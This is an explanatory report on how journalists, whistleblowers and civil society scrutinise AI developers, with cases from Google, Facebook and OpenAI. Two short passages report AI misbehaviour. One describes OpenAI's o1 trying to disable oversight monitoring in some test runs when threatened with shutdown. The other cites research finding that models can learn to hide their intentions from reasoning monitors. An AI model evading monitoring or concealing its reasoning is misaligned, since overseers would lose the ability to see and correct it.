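# Journalists, civil society and whistleblowers as checks on AI developers

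## What an AI company knows that outsiders do not, and how it gets out

Journalists, civil-society groups and whistleblowers act as an informal check on the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. They cannot order a company to do anything, but they can reveal facts it has kept to itself or show that it has not done what it promised. Regulators, judges, customers and sometimes the company's own engineers, who have more direct power, may then act. The history of this scrutiny in AI is short, running from protests inside Google in 2018 to October 2026, when OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) were both in public disputes over inside information.

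Most of the scrutiny falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own products, keep the records of what went wrong and largely decide how much of this to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, compares their position with that of energy companies, which did not fully share with policymakers what they had learned about climate change.

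### What a developer can keep private

A developer may have its newest model for months before anyone outside can use it, and staff can use it for work during that time. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision, may do some of this work. Outsiders cannot test the model and may not know it exists. Bommasani and colleagues argue that oversight has to cover this internal stage too, and note that biosecurity rules govern research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it.

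Test results mostly reach the public when the developer publishes them. In one test of OpenAI's o1 model, testers made it appear that someone was monitoring the model and would shut it down if it acted on its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. The figure is public because OpenAI included it in o1's system card, the document that a developer issues with a new model. If OpenAI had left it out, few people could have noticed. The public also depends largely on developers to release incident logs, the records of what models did wrong in training or in use. Aircraft incidents in the United States go to a federal safety board, but in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were still proposing a comparable reporting system for AI.

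Model design is a commercial secret that also bears on safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. How well people can tell what a model is doing by reading that reasoning is called monitorability, and it is fragile. OpenAI researchers, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found that models may learn to hide their intentions if developers monitor the written reasoning during training. A developer could lose monitorability by changing a model's design or training, and its customers would see only that the model answered well.

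Outsiders also know little about how well developers protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In 2025 it was unclear whether leading developers used access controls or insider-threat detection to protect them. A company that has had a break-in also has reason to keep quiet about it.

Contracts also limit what staff may say. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a company, even with facts that are already public. It deters people most when the company ties it to vested equity (shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned), as OpenAI's exit terms did until 2024. If the agreement is itself confidential, the public does not know why former staff are silent.

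The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues rely on, gives a rough measure of part of this gap by scoring 14 major developers on what they disclosed. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The scores are two years old and are based on reports the developers submitted themselves, so they are a poor guide to any one company today.

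### The ways out

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A leak is the release of non-public information without the owner's permission, whatever the motive. An engineer who reports a danger to her own board is a whistleblower but has leaked nothing, while a lobbyist who gives a reporter a company's draft to embarrass it is only a leaker. The law shields a person from punishment if their report is a protected disclosure, which depends on its content, its recipient and the person's reasonable belief. The same facts can therefore be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in a message to a journalist.

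Insiders often raise concerns first with a manager, a company hotline or the board, and many of those concerns presumably go no further. The company checks the claim itself, sometimes through the people the report is about. The insider risks retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of pay or other punishment for reporting, and may never learn whether anyone looked into the claim.

A regulator is a much stronger check because it can demand documents and question witnesses. A source who goes to a regulator usually has better legal protection too, although statutes and company policies vary considerably in whom and what they protect. But officials act on breaches of law, and Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower protections in many sectors also concentrate on such breaches. An employee who reports that her company released a model without following its own safety policy may be unable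 to cite a law that the company broke.

Reporters check a claim by asking for documents, looking for a second source and putting the story to the company. How well they do this depends on the outlet and on how much of the technical material they understand. The source has often signed a confidentiality agreement and risks dismissal and a lawsuit. The company may also try to identify the source. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy body that supports insiders, lists a case in which OpenAI built a custom tool that used internal Slack messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information. Christopher Wylie risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he told the press in 2018 how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed, as the legal scholar Sonia Katyal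 recounts in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Someone who resigns in public has already given up the job, so the company has less to take away, though equity and future work in the industry may still be at stake. Nobody has to check the claim before it is published. Because a duty of confidence normally outlasts the job, the statement tends to be general, such as a warning about the company's direction, and readers can do little more than judge it by who is making it.

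A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Its claims are based on measurements that others can repeat if they get the same access. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access the evaluator had, and whether the developer paid for the work or limited what the evaluator could disclose. Evaluators who displease a developer can lose their access. Terms of service often prohibit safety research outright, so independent researchers risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for testing in the public interest.

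Lawsuits can force documents and sworn testimony into the open. The opposing side challenges each claim, a judge may rule on it, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. But early filings contain only one party's allegations, and many suits settle before a ruling. Companies can also claim trade secrecy. Katyal describes courts that refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that had produced the evidence against them. People whose emails end up in the court file face a different kind of risk from other sources because they never chose to disclose anything.

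Watchdog groups can check a company without a secret source by comparing its published promises with its visible conduct. Anyone can repeat the comparison, and no insider has to risk a job, although the group may face legal demands or lose its contacts at the company. The method depends on what the company has chosen to publish, so watchdogs have less to check when a developer promises little.

Some people never use any of these routes because they fear punishment, even though nobody has punished them. This chilling effect is hard to measure because unspoken warnings leave no record.

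### How exposure changes conduct

Disclosure works by prompting other people to act. Regulators open investigations, legislators draft bills, and customers leave. Employees object, and people the company hoped to hire join a competitor. In AI, pressure from employees and potential hires may matter most, because few people can do frontier research and several rich companies want to hire them.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in late 2026 that outside pressure on AI companies has a remarkable record given the modest effort put into it. He credited this partly to the companies' staff, many of whom want to do the right thing, so critics find allies inside. He said the companies also fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep them and to hire others. He also said that AI now moves too fast for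 the public to wait for legislation each time. He therefore wants more staff to object or resign, more investigative reporting, and more advocates and informed critics to bring the findings to a wide audience.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is much harder to establish because people remember successes more easily than the times a company waited for criticism to pass. One of Wiblin's examples is a partial success at best. After critics attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, the company said it would rewrite the part on preemption, in which a federal law removes states' power to legislate on the same matter. Wiblin says the promised changes still left out what he cared about most, the power of states to halt a dangerous model.

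Research on whether press coverage changes how companies in general behave is also divided. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) reviews this research. One study found that Russian firms improved their governance after negative coverage in the Anglo-American press. Another found that companies did not change executive pay in response to press coverage.

### The case for confidentiality, and the ways scrutiny misfires

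Companies have reasons for secrecy even when they have done nothing wrong. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor can copy a published one cheaply. A detailed account of a security hole may reach attackers before anyone has fixed it. People also speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published. If their memos could leak, a safety researcher who thinks a launch is too risky and a colleague who disagrees may both write less down, which would make the decision worse. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, mention a related worry that managers may see a reporting hotline as a digital record that an opponent in court could subpoena.

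Bommasani and colleagues accept that such trade-offs are real, but think AI companies are still far from the point where more openness would necessarily do them much harm. Competitors already know some of what the public does not. A developer can describe a risk in general terms without explaining how to cause the harm. Details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it, as in computer security, and commercially sensitive material can go to a government that keeps it safe. This answers the objection about trade secrets fairly well, but the concern about candour less well, because leaking an internal argument can make people guarded even when it reveals no valuable secret.

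Scrutiny can also cause panic, which is public alarm stronger than the available evidence supports. This can easily happen when a public account oversimplifies a finding by dropping the limits or context it depends on. A headline about an AI that tries to switch off its monitors would be accurate for the o1 test, but most readers would not guess that it happened in one run out of twenty, in a situation that testers had set up. Bommasani and colleagues cite this result and several like it, and judge that none of them likely demonstrates an immediate risk.

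Capture occurs when a party with a stake in the outcome steers a disclosure, a watchdog or a news outlet. That party may be a rival, a funder or the company under scrutiny. For example, Heese and colleagues cite research showing that local newspapers slant their coverage in favour of local firms, which buy advertising from them. A captured disclosure can still be true, as when a rival leaks a genuine document, but the rival may have held back other information.

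### Evidence from other industries

There have been too few AI cases to measure which routes work, but economists have measured this for corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Journal of Finance*, 2010) started from shareholder lawsuits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. It excluded suits that looked frivolous, such as those that courts had dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004, "alleged" because the companies settled before a verdict. The economists found about 800 news articles per case and used them to work out who had first brought each case to light.

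In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own governance exposed the wrongdoing. Employees exposed 17% of these cases, the media 13% and industry regulators another 13%. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%. Weighting cases by the size of the fines and settlements raises the media's share to 24%, which suggests that reporters mostly pursue large cases. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure.

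These shares depend on a strict rule that assigns each case to whoever exposed it first. The authors credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the Enron whistleblower. They admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off a reporter, which would make the figure for employees too low. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they gain from spreading bad news, but they don't want to be seen doing it. The authors therefore reassigned a case to short sellers when bets against the company had jumped in the three months before the exposure.

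In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees who gave their names alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly altered their responsibilities. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. Financial rewards made a difference. A federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30% of the money recovered, and in health care, where such claims are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no effect from the legal protection for whistleblowers that Congress passed after Enron.

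All of this concerns frauds that somebody caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same researchers, uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many go undetected. About a fifth of large listed companies had been Andersen clients, and after late 2001 new auditors, reporters and short sellers examined their books with unusual suspicion. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the collapse, an assumption the paper tests and finds reasonable, the difference in exposed fraud between the two groups shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. For example, if heavy scrutiny exposes three times as much fraud as normal scrutiny, then normal scrutiny catches at most a third. That is close to the paper's actual estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

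Heese and colleagues studied whether the press deters misconduct as well as exposing it. They used 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters from workplace safety to pollution, at 10,647 facilities of listed American firms between 2000 and 2017. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change at facilities whose local newspaper closed with the change over the same period at facilities where none did. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

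A town in decline might lose its newspaper and its safety standards at the same time, so the study tested whether the newspaper itself mattered. The effect appeared mainly in counties with only one local paper, and at facilities of the larger or more newsworthy firms that a paper would have watched. It also held for closures traced to the arrival of Craigslist, which took classified advertising from newspapers. The number of violations rose only slightly, and most of the result comes from the increase in penalties. But the data include only violations that an agency detected, so the true increase is probably larger.

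Stubben and Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of reporting hotlines. Firms with more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, which suggests that a high number of reports is a sign of a company that hears about trouble early rather than one in trouble. According to *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), their summary of an earlier version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending suits over three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. These associations do not show that internal reporting prevents lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and stay out of court.

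### What may not carry over to AI

The largest difference is that fraud and pollution are illegal, while much of what people fear from frontier developers, such as a rushed release or shortened testing, may break no law. When there is an offence, there is a regulator to tell, a penalty that can be measured and sometimes a reward for reporting it. AI researchers may even have a financial incentive to stay silent, because those with valuable equity can lose a fortune by speaking and there is no recovered public money for them to share. If rewards explain much of the 41% in health care, the 14% in other industries is a better guide to AI, and even that may be too high.

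Dyck and colleagues found that inside access made a detector 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but that this advantage disappeared once they weighted cases by size. Their study covered listed companies, which publish audited accounts that outsiders can examine. Developers' safety tests have no equally standardised public record, so reporters may miss even important problems at AI companies.

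The hotline data apply least to AI companies. Human-resources complaints made up 54.9% of the reports that Stubben and Welch examined and workplace safety 8.1%, while accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines, made up 0.7%. A busy hotline at an AI company could receive many reports about disputes with managers and none about whether a model is safe to release. The newspaper study suggests that companies behave better when someone nearby is watching, an idea that isn't specific to factories. But the study compares thousands of sites, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and no comparable group that the press ignores.

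### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

AIWI's case collection is the nearest thing to a dataset on AI whistleblowing. The group identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026. Six involve named insiders, and in most of these the insider went to the company before going outside it. Shane Jones of Microsoft, for example, complained in 2024 about violent and harmful pictures from an AI image generator, first inside the company and then to regulators and the public. Microsoft changed the product, and the collection lists him as still working there. The other 16 published cases are anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 about OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Anthropic.

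AIWI reports that every named case had an impact on the company and that two significantly influenced new legislation. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as impact and probably would not have included a disclosure that nobody noticed. The group also offers confidential advice and legal contacts to people considering speaking up, so it has some interest in showing that doing so is worthwhile. It asked the whistleblowers to review and endorse the case studies but did not contact the companies. Its finding that personal outcomes are not always bad rests on six people, too few to counter the 82% figure from the fraud study.

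Of the sixteen anonymous cases, six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. AIWI presents this as a pattern of the same organisations recurring, but it could as easily reflect where reporters have good sources or which companies have more unhappy staff. The summaries draw on already public material, mostly press coverage, so a case that appears in both a newspaper and the collection still has only one source.

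## Google in 2018 and Facebook in 2021: earlier disclosures at technology firms

In 2018, Google employees turned a little-known military contract into a public dispute, and the company let the contract lapse. Three years later, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to a newspaper, a regulator and Congress. Both cases are old enough to show what the companies did after public attention faded, although neither was about a frontier model.

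### How Google's staff learned of Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, started in April 2017, that uses machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch, so the software would go through it first and flag what mattered. In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract to help. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, on terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

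In early 2018, someone shared details of the Pentagon contract on an internal Google mailing list, and word spread within the company. Employees who had no permission to speak publicly then talked to the technology site Gizmodo, which revealed the contract that March in Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told Gizmodo that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, and that the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

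More than 3,000 employees had joined the protest by mid-April, according to Fortune (2018). Their petition asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that it also asked him to publish and enforce a clear policy on such work. About a dozen people resigned. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

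Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to calm staff by telling a meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. According to internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, and expected revenue was $250 million a year as the programme grew. Aileen Black, one of the sales staff, had predicted in the same emails that Google's role would "eventually get out", and suggested announcing it on the company's own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, feared the story would be "red meat to the media". Google announced nothing, so its employees heard the news from colleagues and reporters, which probably made them angrier.

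The emails appeared on 31 May. The next morning Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract, though work would continue until it expired in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) attributed the decision to months of pressure. One day is too short for the emails alone to explain the decision, but they had made the $9 million figure hard to defend. Google did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts.

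Days later Google published a set of AI principles that listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

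The company also wrote that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The petition's signers had wanted Google to give up "warfare technology" altogether, but employees could now hold the company to a published promise.

### Who took over the work

Project Maven continued after Google stopped building image-recognition software for it. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker said Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. By December 2019 the press had identified the new contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company (AI News, 2019).

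Palantir has since built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. An operator can pick a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the system become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. By then every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

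The protest therefore changed which company did the work, but there is little sign that it held back the programme for long. Many of the people who signed wanted their own employer out of the business of war, and for several years they largely got that. The protest was much less successful as an attempt to slow the military's use of AI.

### How long Google's pledge lasted

In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and removed the wording on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The new text still refers to international law and human rights, and it includes a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. In 2018 Google had applied that test to harmful technology in general but had ruled out weapons whatever the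 benefits, a ban that lasted about six years and eight months.

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. When employees held sit-ins against it in April 2024, Google fired about 28 of them, and a protest group put the eventual number at about 50. HR NEWS, a newsletter on workplace disputes, reports both counts, along with the company's explanation that the protesters had occupied offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. Some of those fired said they had not entered the offices. The firings do not prove that Google had become less tolerant of dissent, since occupying an office is different from signing a petition, but they probably made other employees more cautious.

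Google took on military work soon after it dropped the pledge. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform that ran on Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The work extended to classified networks in late April. The Pentagon, now called the War Department, has since listed Google among eight companies with agreements to put their AI on such networks.

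The April contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI explains that this statement has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions and has agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. These terms are public because someone described them to the news outlet The Information. Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

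### Why the 2026 protest failed where the first had worked

More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed the contract the same day. The number of signatures later reached about 1,000, far fewer than the thousands collected in 2018.

The employees based their letter on the argument that harmful uses on a classified network "may occur without our knowledge" (Financial Express, *‘We call on you, Sundar’*, 2026). In 2018 the data was unclassified and engineers could discuss the project on a mailing list. With classified work, even Google may not know how its model is being used, and anyone who does know could go to prison for telling a reporter. Disclosure is a much weaker check on this kind of contract, because staff may have nothing to disclose beyond the contract itself.

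The company had also made it harder for staff to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position. If she is right about the mailing lists, Google responded to the success of the first protest by closing a channel that had contributed to it.

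Google could also say in 2026 that its competitors had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon then called it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court. In 2018 Google risked losing one contract by withdrawing, but by 2026 it might have lost far more of its government business by refusing. The available evidence does not show which of these changes mattered most.

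Some employees resigned, including Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who left in June. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. A Google director also quit in June, complaining that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*).

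Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have a limited view of how the Pentagon used its AI. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on electricity grids, objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and explained her reasons to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports this claim alongside Google's response that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Neither resignation revealed much about how the military used Google's AI. Liguori said she was sure that Gemini had been used in war but admitted that she had no full list of what it had done.

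Some of the remaining staff have turned to labour law. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked a British arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 employees in London. They want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). A right in a collective agreement would be harder for Google to remove than its 2018 principles were, because the company could not rewrite the agreement on its own.

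### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru's job co-leading Google's AI ethics team ended in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. The paper, which she co-wrote, described the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that the company tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave.

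The two sides agree on most of the sequence of events, but Gebru says that Google then fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation and made it immediate because of an email she had sent to colleagues criticising the company. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and omitted relevant work. Many colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced its review rules so strictly. When the paper came out the following March, the dispute had already brought it far more readers than a conference paper usually gets.

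### Haugen's documents and where she took them

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on its civic integrity team, which dealt with misinformation and election interference. The company broke up the team after the American election of 2020. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed research reports, presentations and staff discussions on Facebook's internal network, much of which was open to any employee. Facebook pointed out that many of the documents covered subjects she had never worked on, and that she had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Those are fair reasons to question her interpretation of the documents, but the company did not claim that they were fake.

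She took the material to three places, each able to do something the others could not. The *Wall Street Journal* had reporters who could spend months reading it and ask Facebook to respond to their findings before publication. Its series began in September 2021, while her name was still secret.

The Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate, but as a financial regulator it has no authority over teenagers' mental health. Haugen's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, therefore filed at least eight complaints alleging that Facebook had misled investors. The complaints compared executives' public statements with the company's own research. They presented a safety concern as a possible breach of law, and filing them gave Haugen firmer legal protection than she had as the newspaper's source.

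Once Haugen gave her name in a television interview on 3 October 2021, Congress could question her in public, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Her lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies of the documents, which a group of news organisations obtained and reported on later that month. Readers no longer had to rely on one newspaper's selection from the documents, although Haugen had still chosen which documents to disclose.

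She had help from people with their own views on large technology companies. Politico reported that Luminate, a foundation backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, handled her press relations in Europe. Omidyar had long supported critics of these companies. Such help may have affected how widely the documents spread and which ones got attention, but Facebook's researchers had written them before any of these supporters were involved.

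Facebook soon restricted access to some of its internal discussion groups about safety. As at Google, employees could see less of the company's problems after one of them had made those problems public. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and its internal chatbot rules leaked in 2025.

### One in three teenage girls

The best-known finding came from Facebook's research on Instagram. Researchers asked users whether they had recently experienced problems such as loneliness, anxiety or feeling bad about their bodies, and asked those who had whether Instagram made the problem better, made it worse or had no effect. Among teenage girls who reported a body image problem, about 32% said Instagram made it worse, 22% said it made it better and 46% said it had no effect.

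The survey covered thousands of users, but the 32% is a share only of the girls who had reported the problem, a group of about 150 according to NPR, the American public radio network. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. If half the girls surveyed had reported the problem, for example, those who said Instagram made it worse would be 16% of all the girls surveyed.

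The *Journal* headlined its article "Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls". The article quoted the finding with its qualification that the girls already felt bad about their bodies. It also quoted the title of a Facebook slide, which gave the figure as one in three teen girls and omitted the qualification. Politicians and other news outlets mostly repeated the shorter version, often saying that Instagram harms a third of teenage girls. The oversimplification therefore started inside Facebook, in a slide that its researchers had written for colleagues who knew the background.

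Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who were already struggling. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also said that some of the other research came from conversations with only 40 teenagers, and that none of it could show cause and effect. These points are mostly right. The girls reported how they thought Instagram affected them, but they could not know how they would have felt without it. The 11 results that Facebook preferred have the same weakness.

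Facebook's complaint that people had misread its leaked research was weakened because nobody outside the company could test it. Two senators had asked Facebook in August 2021 for its research on children's mental health, but it did not hand the research over. It published two of the slide decks, with notes on how to read them, only at the end of September, after the *Journal*'s article and a day before one of its executives was due to testify. Even then it did not release the individual survey answers. Independent researchers who thought the press had overstated the findings also wanted Facebook to share its data, because only the company could compare how teenagers felt with what they had done on the app.

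Although the popular claim was exaggerated, Facebook's researchers had found a group of vulnerable girls, many of whom said the product made them feel worse, and had thought this important enough to tell their colleagues. This narrower finding still gave the company something to act on.

### What followed at Facebook

The quickest result came on 27 September 2021, when Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook probably acted when it did because of Haugen's documents, though 44 attorneys general had already asked it in May to drop the idea. Two of the senators who questioned her introduced a bill on children's online safety, which passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. Her complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission led to no public case against the company in the years immediately after she filed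 them.

The states had more success. A group of attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram in November 2021, and in October 2023 more than 40 of them sued Meta, most in a joint federal case. New Mexico sued separately that December. In March 2026 a jury there found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its services were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Meta disputed both verdicts.

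It is hard to say how much credit Haugen deserves for this. Investigators learned from her documents what kind of research existed, which helped them decide what to ask for. But by 2026 lawyers had spent years obtaining Meta's internal files through the courts, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had testified in Los Angeles. Neither jury had to decide what the Instagram survey showed.

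## OpenAI's exit agreements and the letters of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and warned them that they could lose their equity if they refused. This contract, which kept former employees quiet, was the first revelation about OpenAI that year, whereas insiders at Google and Facebook had revealed what their companies were doing with their products.

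### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion in early 2024. It paid its staff partly in units, share-like stakes that they could sell only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. People at startups usually regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of what an employee expected to earn, and some people's units were worth millions of dollars.

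The paperwork that employees accepted when they joined OpenAI required anyone who left to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to bring legal claims against a former employer, and few new employees seem to have given the requirement much thought. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a report for the news site Vox, described a much broader exit agreement that barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it.

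In exchange, the person could keep their vested units. A contract normally has to give each side something, which lawyers call consideration, but OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to decide quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a representative said the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity". A week left little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of one's savings, and most people signed.

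One former employee rejected the first set of papers and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new ones, which said that anyone who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them. OpenAI had given itself the power to choose who took part in a tender offer when it drew up the incorporation documents of the company that handled its equity. The documents also let it cancel, at its "sole and absolute discretion", the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

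The secrecy clause protected the arrangement because former employees who had signed could not explain their silence, warn a friend who was considering a job at OpenAI, or compare terms with other former staff without risking their equity. According to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, the equity provision dated from 2019, so it had been in place for about five years when the public learned of it.

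### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI's progress and work on its governance. He told Roose (2024) of the *New York Times* that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. His vested units were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and he was prepared to lose them.

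Because he had not signed, the secrecy clause did not bind him, and he could say publicly that he had lost confidence in OpenAI and that refusing to sign had a cost. He still owed the company ordinary confidentiality about its work.

Kokotajlo also told Roose there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, a view many readers would find extreme. Some of the former employees who spoke out with him had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios. But his account of the contract did not depend on any forecast, and anyone with a copy could check it. His willingness to lose $1.7 million is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecasts were right.

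### What Vox published in May

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led the team responsible for keeping future, much more capable AI under control. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and people outside the company speculated about why. On 17 May he said he thought OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. Piper published her story the same day, giving a simpler reason why so few former employees had spoken out.

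OpenAI did not comment in time for publication, but later told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked if it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologised on 18 May. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it and he had not known about it.

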